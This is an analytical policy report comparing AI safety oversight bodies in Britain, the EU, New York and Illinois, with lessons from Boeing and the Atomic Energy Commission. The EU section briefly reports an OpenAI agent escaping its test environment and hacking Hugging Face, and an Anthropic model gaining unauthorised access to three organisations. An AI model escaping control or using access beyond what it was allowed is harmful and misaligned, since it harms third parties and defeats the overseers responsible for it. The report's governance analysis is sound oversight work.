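Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on November 18. The report proposed a statutory regulator, separate from AISI, with power to delay or stop the release of a model. AISI would remain the technical expert. The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats.

The committee bases its case on the limits of voluntary cooperation. Developers don't have to give AISI a new model before release or disclose an incident, and nobody has to act "when public and company safety assessments differ", as they do when a finding is contested. The committee counted ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no legal powers to get access to models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, no compulsory incident reports and no power to halt a release.

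The first gap on the list is that nobody has defined which harms and risks are acceptable. The committee held that the government, which answers to Parliament, must decide this, and that research institutions should inform the decision. This is the Red Book's distinction between assessing a risk and managing it, with a different body for each job. The distinction also explains why the committee did not hand the new powers to AISI. The committee credited the institute's success to voluntary cooperation and its ability to attract talent, and wanted to protect both.

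Suppose a developer rejects an AISI finding, saying the testers gave its model unrealistic tools. Today ministers can call the company and AISI can publish the finding, but the company can still release the model the same day. A regulator could delay the release while AISI repeated the test with ordinary tools. If the regulator then blocked the model, its officials would have to defend that decision, while AISI's testers would have to defend only their measurement.

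One weakness of the plan is that separating the two bodies may not preserve developers' goodwill. If AISI's findings regularly lead the regulator to stop releases, a company will see little difference between being tested by AISI and being tested by the regulator. A legal right of access would partly make up for the lost goodwill. It could give testers the model, and perhaps a version without safeguards, but it would be harder to make an engineer point out something the testers had missed.

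The regulator's reach would also be limited because, as the committee acknowledged, most of the advanced models come from American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction. Britain could keep a product off its own market but could not stop a company from training the model or selling it elsewhere. A power to stop releases is useful against an open-weight model only before its weights are published.

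Where the regulator sits would also matter. If ministers in the Cabinet Office kept the power to stop releases, AISI would become an embedded evaluator without changing departments.

Two months earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) had also called for a new regulator, mostly for other reasons, and for a dedicated AI bill for it to enforce. The committee had received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. The harms it cited included sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, facial recognition in public places and software that flags workers for discipline. It found that several regulators each dealt with some of these harms, but that no single body coordinated their work.

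Ministers said in 2025 that AISI's work did not focus on bias and discrimination, so it would be of limited help to that regulator. A single regulator covering both committees' concerns would need a second group of experts or an institute with a wider remit.

### Other ways to change AISI's powers

Parliament could give AISI only the right to demand models for testing. Developers could no longer refuse a test, but AISI still could not punish them for the result. This would deal with the problem of 2024 with a modest loss of goodwill. It would not settle a dispute, because a company could hand over the model, reject the finding and release the product on schedule. *Guardrails for growth* treats access and the power to stop a release as separate gaps, so a government could secure access first and leave the power to stop releases for later.

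The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommended making AISI an independent arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run day to day. AISI would develop the science of testing, promote international standards and support outside assessments. The think tank was firm that AISI should not become a regulator. Its proposal would reduce pressure from ministers more than dependence on developers, since AISI would have no legal powers and would still have to ask developers for their models.

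ControlAI, a campaign group, instead proposed turning AISI into an independent regulator with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. The people who understand the models would then hold the powers, and no finding would be lost in passing from one office to another. But AISI would have to defend both its test and its penalty, and admitting an error in one would undermine the other. After July's accident, it would also be enforcing rules on safe testing that it had recently failed to follow. A separate regulator could inspect AISI's laboratory as well as the companies'.

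ControlAI cites Peter Kyle, then the secretary of state responsible for AI, as saying that Labour would work to make AI developers' voluntary safety commitments mandatory, but no such law followed.

Ministers have since kept using the voluntary system but have said little to defend it. When Byrne asked about regulation in September, Narayan (2026) replied that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". After the October hearing, Byrne said that senior officials had admitted the government had "still not decided how or when it will act", according to the committee's announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

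The closest thing to legislation is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was in the House of Lords in October. Narayan said the government was considering how to strengthen it, for instance so that operators of essential services identify and report near misses involving AI. That might help fill the gap in incident reporting. But the bill is about protecting services such as hospitals and water companies, and nothing Narayan proposed would let anyone stop the release of a model. On the usual two-month timetable, the government's reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due by January 18, 2027.

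## The European Union: an office that both evaluates and fines

In the EU, the organisation that tests models already has the powers that the British committee wanted for a new regulator. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to test a model without its developer's consent, and the European Commission can then take the model off the market. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that the Act defines the office as a "function" of the Commission. The office is therefore not a separate body, although it alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

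### From a request for information to a fine

The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can add others. Developers of models in this group must assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm.

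| Step | Who decides | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission | Answer by the deadline or risk a fine |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The AI Office, after consulting the member states' board | Object to an outside expert |
| Alert (Article 90) | A majority of the scientific panel sends it; the AI Office decides whether to act | No formal role |
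| Measures, up to a recall (Article 93) | The Commission | Offer binding commitments |
| Fine (Article 101) | The Commission | Reply to preliminary findings |
| Review | The Court of Justice | Challenge the decision or the fine |

Suppose the AI Office suspects that an American company's model can carry out cyberattacks with little human help. In the Commission's online edition of the Act, Article 91 lets the Commission start by asking the company for documents. If these are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model. The office can also go straight to testing when investigating a systemic risk. It must consult the AI Board, which has one representative per member state, but doesn't need the board's consent.

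The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) then lets the Commission require the company to hand over the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that its own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that engineers can't watch the tests. The regulation gives the company no right to comment on the design of the test or to demand a second run with different tools.

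If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request that the developer take measures to reduce it. The Commission can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses either request. Only the clause on reducing risks mentions an evaluation, so the Commission could apparently request a recall without having tested the model.

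In an emergency, the Commission can act even faster, keeping a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a "prima facie" finding, meaning that at first sight the company seems to have broken the Act. A warning like Amazon's about Fable 5 could lead to such an order before anyone had checked it thoroughly. Unlike the US Commerce Department, the Commission would have to point to a probable breach of the Act as well as a danger.

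A recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act, reproduced by Springlex, gives a developer facing these measures the procedural rights in the EU's general regulation on market surveillance of products. The rules for fines are more detailed. Article 101 requires the Commission to send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The developer gets at least 21 days and 50 pages for that reply, not counting evidence in annexes. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the documents in the Commission's file without redactions. But the developer has no right to the internal documents of the Commission or the scientific panel, so it might never see a memo in which a tester at the AI Office doubted the result.

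The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, it can also review the Commission's other decisions under the Act.

### Testing for an industrial and trade authority

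The Commission also runs EU industrial policy and negotiates trade agreements, and the AI Office shares some of this work. The Commission's *European AI Office* lists the office's tasks, which include investigating developers and encouraging AI businesses in order to improve the EU's "competitiveness and economic growth". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner who speaks for the office, is the executive vice-president for "Technological Sovereignty", which usually means depending less on foreign technology.

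A finding against a US company would therefore invite two opposite suspicions. The company could say that the Commission was helping European rivals such as the French developer Mistral. If the Commission asked only for a small fix, critics could say it was being lenient to protect a trade deal. The US government might side with the company, since CAISI's mandate includes guarding American technology against burdensome foreign rules.

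A finding that goes against known political pressure is especially believable, as the invented example of slanted reports showed. At the Commission, outsiders would struggle to tell which way the pressure ran, since a harsh finding about a US model might please industrial policy officials and alarm trade negotiators. A harsh finding about a Mistral model would be easier to believe, because few people in the Commission would have wanted it.

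The Commission has also spoken publicly about the companies it might have to judge. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that on September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. This was a reasonable reaction to serious incidents, but if the AI Office now tests one of those models and finds it well controlled, it will contradict its own institution's spokesman.

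### The scientific panel

The main outside check on the AI Office is a panel of 60 independent experts, which the Commission appointed on June 1, 2026. The panel advises on testing methods and can send the office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model. Article 90 allows an alert when the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk group.

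The European Commission chooses the members after an open call, for renewable two-year terms. Its *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) caps each European country at three members and reserves at least four-fifths of the seats for nationals of the EU and its close partners, such as Norway. During their term, members can't work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The ban doesn't cover earlier work, so a former employee of a developer can join. Members must also publish a declaration of interests.

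These rules do less to separate the panel from the Commission. Members are protected by a ban on taking instructions from anyone, but the AI Office and the Commission's research centre jointly run the panel's secretariat. The secretariat manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission also appoints the chair, on the panel's recommendation.

In August the Commission announced, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), that Alessandro Abate of Oxford would be the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. The Commission's list of panel members, on a page updated in November, includes an Alessandro Abate from Italy. If this is the same person, an adviser to the office can vote on alerts that the office has to judge.

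The panel can start work on an alert without the AI Office's permission, but a majority of members must vote to send it, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. Getting evidence is harder because only a member appointed as rapporteur to lead a task can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. A third of the panel must support the request, and the AI Office can refuse it. The regulation provides pay only for tasks the office has requested, so members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are apparently unpaid.

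The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act. This is close to a duty to reply, which legally obliges a decision-maker to answer a finding in writing, with reasons, by a deadline. But the regulation doesn't require the office to give reasons when it closes an alert, although it does when the office refuses a request for documents. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* says alerts are meant to "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", whereas Article 90 says only that the Commission "may" use its powers.

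The public might not learn of a rejected alert either. The secretariat has to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, but it isn't clear that this covers alerts, and there are exceptions for trade secrets and the EU's "strategic interests". The panel's one other public outlet is a hearing with outside witnesses, which the chair can request if three members ask. The secretariat must publish the hearing's conclusions.

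### Outside experts and contractors

The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations, either from the panel or through an open call. When it checks an expert's independence, it has to consider contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, as well as shared owners, staff or resources. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. Christoph thinks few people are qualified to test frontier models, so banning everyone with a recent contract might not leave enough candidates.

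A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may dismiss the expert in response only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. This makes it hard for a company to delay a test by challenging the expert. It also means that a plausible but unproven conflict of interest could remain unresolved until the result comes out, and the company would certainly raise it then.

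The AI Office also buys technical work. MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) describes a €9 million tender in six lots covering risks such as cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, leads the group that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the group will supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models.

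Contractors bring skills the office lacks, and their reputations give them a reason to resist pressure over a result. But the Commission decides what to buy from them and whether to hire them again. They would be a stronger safeguard if they could publish their results whatever the Commission decided to do about them.

### What the office has done since August

The €9 million is the clearest public figure for the EU's spending on technical work, and it is much smaller than the annual budget of Britain's institute. Most people in the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to the parliamentary reply reported by Pisonero Hernández. But they can't spend all their time on tests, because the office as a whole has well over 100 responsibilities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

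The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the AI Act, has since extended the AI Office's supervision to AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and to those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The consolidated text of July 27, 2026 marks no changes to the office's testing powers in Articles 91 and 92.

So far the office has mostly asked questions. In August it sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Mätzler reports that developers of systemic-risk models were also asked about their extra duties.

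In October Virkkunen said the office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, connects the office's requests to those two companies with incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient. It isn't clear whether these requests were part of the August round.

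As of early December, the Commission does not seem to have announced an evaluation under Article 92, a recall or a fine. The scientific panel held a special meeting on October 9 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, but no alert appears to have followed. The procedural rules don't require the AI Office to announce an evaluation, so one could be under way. As far as outsiders can tell, the EU has not yet had a contested finding.

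### Where the first dispute would begin

The first dispute could be about the Act's scope. According to Bot Mutiny, legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the summer's incidents. It covers models on the EU market, but the OpenAI agent escaped during the company's own testing. A company could therefore refuse to answer a request for information, and the Court of Justice might have to rule on what the Act covers before the AI Office had tested anything.

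The first dispute over a test result would probably arise under Article 93, when the Commission has to show "serious and substantiated concern". Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues that neither the Act nor its guidance specifies how far a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction. If the AI Office found that a model completed a cyberattack in three of ten attempts, the company could accept the figure but still say that the risk was acceptable, or reject the figure because the testers had removed the model's safeguards.

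That argument might take place in private. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical talks with developers a "first tool of choice". If a company offers during these talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the company's promises binding and close the case. This could fix a dangerous model much faster than a lawsuit. But unless the Commission published the evaluation, outsiders would not know whether the office had measured the danger correctly or the company had persuaded it to lower its estimate.

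### A separate agency

In June 2023, during negotiations over the AI Act, the European Parliament proposed making the AI Office an independent EU body with its own legal personality. The final law left the office in the Commission. A separate agency could publish its findings under its own name, and the Commission would have to explain any decision that departed from them. The EU already splits the work this way for pesticides. The European Food Safety Authority assesses them but does not take the final decision.

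The opposing view is that the Court and the scientific panel provide enough independence, while an office inside the Commission keeps its legal access to models and its daily contact with the decision-makers. This is fairly convincing for findings that are too harsh, because a company facing a fine of billions of euros has the money and the motive to sue, and judges independent of both sides would hear the case. But a case can take years, by which time the model is probably obsolete, and EU judges usually check complex technical assessments for obvious errors instead of redoing them.

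The argument is much weaker for findings that are too mild. No developer will appeal against a report that its model is safe, and outsiders would find it hard to get a case heard. The remaining check is the panel, but the AI Office can close the panel's alert without giving reasons. Creating a new agency would require a change to the Act, but the Commission could require the Office to give and publish its reasons by amending the panel's implementing regulation.

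## New York and Illinois: an office in a financial regulator, and private auditors

New York has also put an AI office inside a regulator, but that office reviews what developers write about their models and can't require them to hand over a model for testing. In Illinois, the closest review is left to private auditors, whom developers must hire every year from 2028. Both laws mainly target developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Both address "catastrophic" risk, meaning a model's contribution to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

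### New York's office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). From January 1, 2027, an office called DIGIT in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will administer the act. The office will mostly read documents, and it answers to the department's superintendent, whom the governor appoints. Its first full-time employee is a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at an AI security company, according to Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

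The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists those documents. Each large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model is dangerous and how it responds if so. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. About every three months, it must also send the office a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks of using its models internally.

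Developers have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", but the definition is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A developer would probably have to report an incident like the OpenAI agent's hack of Hugging Face only if the agent had also deceived the developer to get around its controls on the agent.

Nothing in the Act lets DIGIT demand a model or send in testers. Government Technology wrote that the office "will assess large frontier developers", which makes it sound like a testing centre, but in the Act "assess" means that the department charges developers their share of the office's costs. The office can write further rules, but the Act's examples all concern information, such as what a company must disclose after an incident, so a rule requiring access to unreleased models would probably be challenged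 in court. The office could presumably test models that are on sale, as any customer can, if it hired people who knew how.

Suppose a developer reports that its new model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, and outside researchers find that it can. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But a statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time, which would protect a developer that used a defensible test and got the wrong answer. DIGIT would have no result of its own to compare with the company's, so the attorney general would have to rely on internal documents, a whistleblower, or another organization's tests, such as those by Britain's institute.

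This arrangement does separate reading companies' filings from punishing violations. Voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the current attorney general announced an AI enforcement team in November. DIGIT itself can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to register or for registering false information.

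Large developers pay the full cost of running the scheme in "pro rata" shares, though the Act doesn't specify what the shares are in proportion to. A regulator that depends on industry money may come to see the industry as its customer, a concern also raised about the fees drug companies pay to the US medicines regulator. In New York, a developer can't punish the office by withholding its share, because it can't legally operate a frontier model in the state without paying. The superintendent has more power over the office than the companies do. The Act gives the head of the office no fixed term and no right to publish without the superintendent's approval.

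From 2028, DIGIT must send an annual report to the governor and legislative leaders. It must anonymise and combine the incident information in that report, and the incident reports it receives are exempt from the state's public records law. The annual report can include anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, which seems broad enough to cover criticism of a named company.

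Being inside a financial regulator may help the office share safety reports with other states. Keshav Narayan (2026) proposed in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential AI safety reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already have.

### Illinois's auditors

Illinois's law, SB 315, passed the state Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It shares much with New York's, including a levy on developers and fines of the same size. Its main addition is the annual audit. New York and California only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls "a self-described policy commitment".

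The audit checks whether a developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks, public reports and honest statements. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to describe any material deviation, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to test a model. The auditor should notice if a company made 10 attempts at each dangerous task when its framework promised 50. But if the framework promised only 10, the company can pass the audit even if its test misses most of what the model can do.

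Auditors do not need a licence, but they must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Such standards hardly exist yet for AI safety. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complains that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". That is a little harsh, since some organisations, such as METR, already do related work, though only a few.

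The law protects the auditor's independence mainly by barring either party from having a financial interest in the other and barring the developer from making the fee depend on the result. The auditor must also disclose any conflicts of interest among its staff. But a developer can replace a strict auditor the following year or keep a friendly one for a decade. Audits of company accounts have more safeguards. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes lead audit partners rotate, bans auditors from selling many other services to the same client, and puts a public board in charge of inspecting audit firms.

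An Illinois auditor will see far more than DIGIT. It gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer can require the auditor to read them on site, forbid it to copy them and restrict its note-taking. An auditor who can't keep notes will find it hard to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It chooses the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain them as far as those concerns allow. The state also gets the redacted copy. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. The drafters exempted any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests,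 so they may have expected it to obtain some full reports anyway, for instance in a lawsuit.

| | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the developer | A state office | A private firm that the developer chooses |
| What the examiner sees | What the developer publishes or reports | Internal documents as well |
| Explicit power to test models | None | None |
| Who pays the examiner | All large developers, through a levy | The developer under audit |
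| What comes out | An annual report to state leaders, with incidents anonymised | A summary and a redacted audit report for each developer |

### Free of ministers, paid by the client

No governor can fire an Illinois auditor or cut its budget, so an auditor could find fault with a company that the governor was courting for a new data centre. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* argues that auditors also have their own reasons to be honest, because they stake their reputation on every report. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's false accounts. But the case is at least as good evidence against this argument, since Andersen approved the accounts despite having a great reputation to lose.

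Letting a developer choose its auditor can bias the results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five firms are qualified, and each has an independent 20% chance of judging a borderline deviation too minor to report. A developer that can sound out all five before signing a contract has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of finding at least one that would not report it. The public would see an honest report from a competent firm and would not know that the developer had consulted four others.

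### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US aviation regulator went further and relied on the manufacturer's own employees. In 2009 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can delegate certification work, authorised a unit inside Boeing to approve designs on its behalf. The unit's members acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid and managed them. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to this unit, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

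The later investigations focused on MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings set it off repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as one complete function in the documents it submitted. Separate groups at the FAA had each received fragments of information about MCAS. The FAA knew too little about it, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. The team also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who did work on the FAA's behalf.

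The House Transportation Committee's final report on the aircraft (2020) cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegated employees who responded had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also described a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the delegated employees knew of this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

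Keeping the work inside the FAA might not have been enough, because the committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers on other safety questions after Boeing objected.

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now has to approve the people a manufacturer appoints to its unit and give them FAA advisers they can talk to directly. The law penalises managers who interfere with them, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, and restricts the delegation of critical design features until the FAA has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing's reorganised unit gave managers fewer opportunities to retaliate, but that they could still do so through pay and furlough rankings.

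An Illinois auditor will be safer from that sort of pressure than a Boeing engineer was, because it isn't part of the developer and can have other clients. New York's office is closer to the FAA's position, since it depends on summaries written by the developer's own staff. But the FAA could demand the missing information and refuse to certify the plane, and neither state has given itself those powers. Illinois also hasn't adopted the most useful reforms of 2020. It doesn't approve auditors or give them a protected way to tell the attorney general that a developer has redacted an important finding. A developer may also impose confidentiality terms, which could even discourage an auditor from trying.

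### Auditors with a government licence

A middle course is for the government to license the private organisations that do the judging. The draft Great American AI Act would do this nationally. California took a step towards it on September 9, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for designating verification organisations, while AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date bars unregistered people from conducting the audits it covers. Those audits assess whether internal controls, processes or systems comply with state law, so, like Illinois's, they need not involve testing a model. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing.

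Licensing counters an auditor's fear of losing a client, because a firm that approves everything could lose the right to work for any developer. Common standards would also make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. A minister who disliked a finding could not simply rewrite it, because the auditor would have signed it and would keep its own records.

The minister might be able to threaten to withdraw a lax auditor's licence, but the threat may not be credible if only three or four organisations are qualified and the law requires an audit every year. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the California bills because they would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported them and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. Its support is some evidence that developers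 could accept such a system, but a company might also welcome a licensed auditor's approval as protection against tougher rules.

Licensing auditors doesn't stop developers from choosing and paying them, and there is good evidence that this matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that others would recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which had the most effect, and a smokestack is easier to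 measure than a safety framework. Still, a state could copy the method cheaply. New York and Illinois already collect a levy from every large developer, and a levy could pay for state-assigned auditors.

Illinois's audits are due to begin a year before California's registry deadline, so the first auditors will probably start work with no licence and few agreed standards.

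## Nuclear safety: advisers overruled inside the US Atomic Energy Commission

The AI disputes are too recent for anyone to know who was right. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had two comparable disputes between 1956 and 1973, one over a planned reactor near Detroit and the other over emergency cooling. Later events showed, at least in part, who was right in each.

In 1954 Congress gave the AEC three jobs: making nuclear weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the official history by the AEC's successor. Promoting nuclear power felt urgent. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would overtake the United States, and Democrats in Congress wanted the government to build power reactors itself because private companies were slow. The AEC's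 safety staff were an embedded evaluator because they worked for the same five commissioners who had to show progress.

### A breeder reactor on Lake Erie

In January 1956 a group of power companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. They later named it after the physicist Enrico Fermi. It was a fast breeder, a type that turns common uranium into plutonium and can make at least as much fuel as it uses. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode when it touches air or water.

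The harder problem was controlling the reaction. Engineers want the chain reaction to weaken as the core heats up, because the reactor then partly regulates itself. In a small experimental breeder reactor in Idaho, heat had sometimes strengthened the reaction instead. During a test there in November 1955, an operator began a slow shutdown, and a scientist then triggered the fast one. The incident lasted about two seconds, but part of the core melted.

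The AEC sent the Detroit application to its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts. On June 6, 1956, the committee wrote that it knew of no facts or calculations showing the reactor to be unsafe at that site. But it found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could run there without endangering the public. It also doubted that the missing data would arrive before the planned opening in 1959 or 1960. It wanted more experiments and, if those didn't settle the matter, a prototype.

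Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist on the committee, told AEC officials that the committee should take the most conservative view of the hazard, and that the commissioners should then decide what chance of an accident to accept, given the programme's national importance. The Red Book recommended much the same division between assessment and management 27 years later.

In 1956, though, the commissioners had no usable risk estimate on which to base their decision. The following year, researchers working for the AEC asked experts to estimate the yearly chance that a reactor would release large amounts of radioactivity outside its containment building. The few who would answer gave figures from one in 100,000 to one in a billion.

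### How the report came out

The committee's letter became public through a dispute over funding. On June 28, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss defended private industry's progress before a hostile House subcommittee. He mentioned that the company would break ground on August 8 and that he planned to attend, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow the reactor. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the advisers' conclusions into the record to support a request for research funds. Murray also told Senator Clinton Anderson about them. Anderson chaired the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC and was feuding with Strauss.

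Anderson asked for the full letter. The AEC offered it on the understanding that his committee would keep it "administratively confidential", and he sent it back. Michigan's governor asked too, and the AEC refused him outright.

Harold Price, who ran the licensing staff, had already given the company a copy in mid-June. The commissioners discovered this in the autumn, after trade unions had accused them of suppressing the letter. They then released it and admitted to Anderson's committee that asking for confidentiality had been a mistake.

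The AEC had some decent reasons for secrecy. Price said he had misread the letter himself until he talked to the advisers who wrote it, and he expected others to misread it too. Commissioner Willard Libby feared that good people would refuse to serve if the public could see their individual positions. Most of the advisers also disliked the idea of routinely releasing their reports. But none of these reasons justified showing the letter to the company and not to the state of Michigan. In July the company amended its application to answer the advisers' criticisms, before Michigan was allowed to read them.

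### Whether the Commission overruled its advisers

Price's staff was more optimistic than the committee and recommended a construction permit because the company had promised to run many of the tests the committee wanted. On August 2 the commissioners approved it three to one, with Murray against. They called the permit "conditional", meaning the company had to resolve the safety doubts before it could operate the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted the AEC would not ordinarily grant a permit on this basis, but said waiting might delay a very important programme. Murray asked for the press release to mention the split vote, but the others declined.

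The AEC issued the permit on August 4, four days before the groundbreaking ceremony. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank, wrongly says that Strauss attended the ceremony while the application was still under review. That would have looked worse, but he did accept the invitation during the review, which was damaging enough.

Not all the advisers felt overruled. Their chairman, Rogers McCullough, told them a week later that he thought the Commission had not gone against their advice, and called the result "temporarily a happy solution". In their letter, the advisers had not told the AEC to refuse a permit. Walker and Wellock seem right to judge that the AEC's wish for visible progress outweighed the committee's reservations. Reasonable officials could still have voted as the majority did, but the way the majority treated the letter is much harder to defend.

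The AEC's critics had their own interests. Many of the Democrats who attacked the permit had just lost a narrow House vote on government-built reactors, and the Detroit case was a chance to embarrass the Republican administration. Anderson suggested to the head of the United Automobile Workers that the union challenge the permit, and three unions did so on August 31. None of these critics opposed nuclear power, but they were in a dispute over who should build the reactors, and the safety question, though real, was also useful to them in that dispute.

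### The law of 1957

Anderson ordered a study of whether Congress should split the AEC, require public hearings and publish safety reports. The AEC opposed all three. It argued that after a split, good engineers would not want to join an agency that only regulated, and the regulators would lose daily contact with the AEC's laboratories. These are the usual arguments for embedded evaluators. Congressional staff accepted the AEC's case for the time being, mainly because of the recruitment problem, but expected it to weaken once nuclear power became a commercial business.

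Anderson then attached the other two reforms to a bill that the AEC badly wanted. Private insurers would cover a reactor for no more than $60 million, and some manufacturers threatened to leave the business unless the government covered larger accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of August 1957 added $500 million of government cover. It also established the advisory committee in law, made its reports on licence applications public and required hearings on reactor applications. The AEC muted its objections to avoid losing the insurance.

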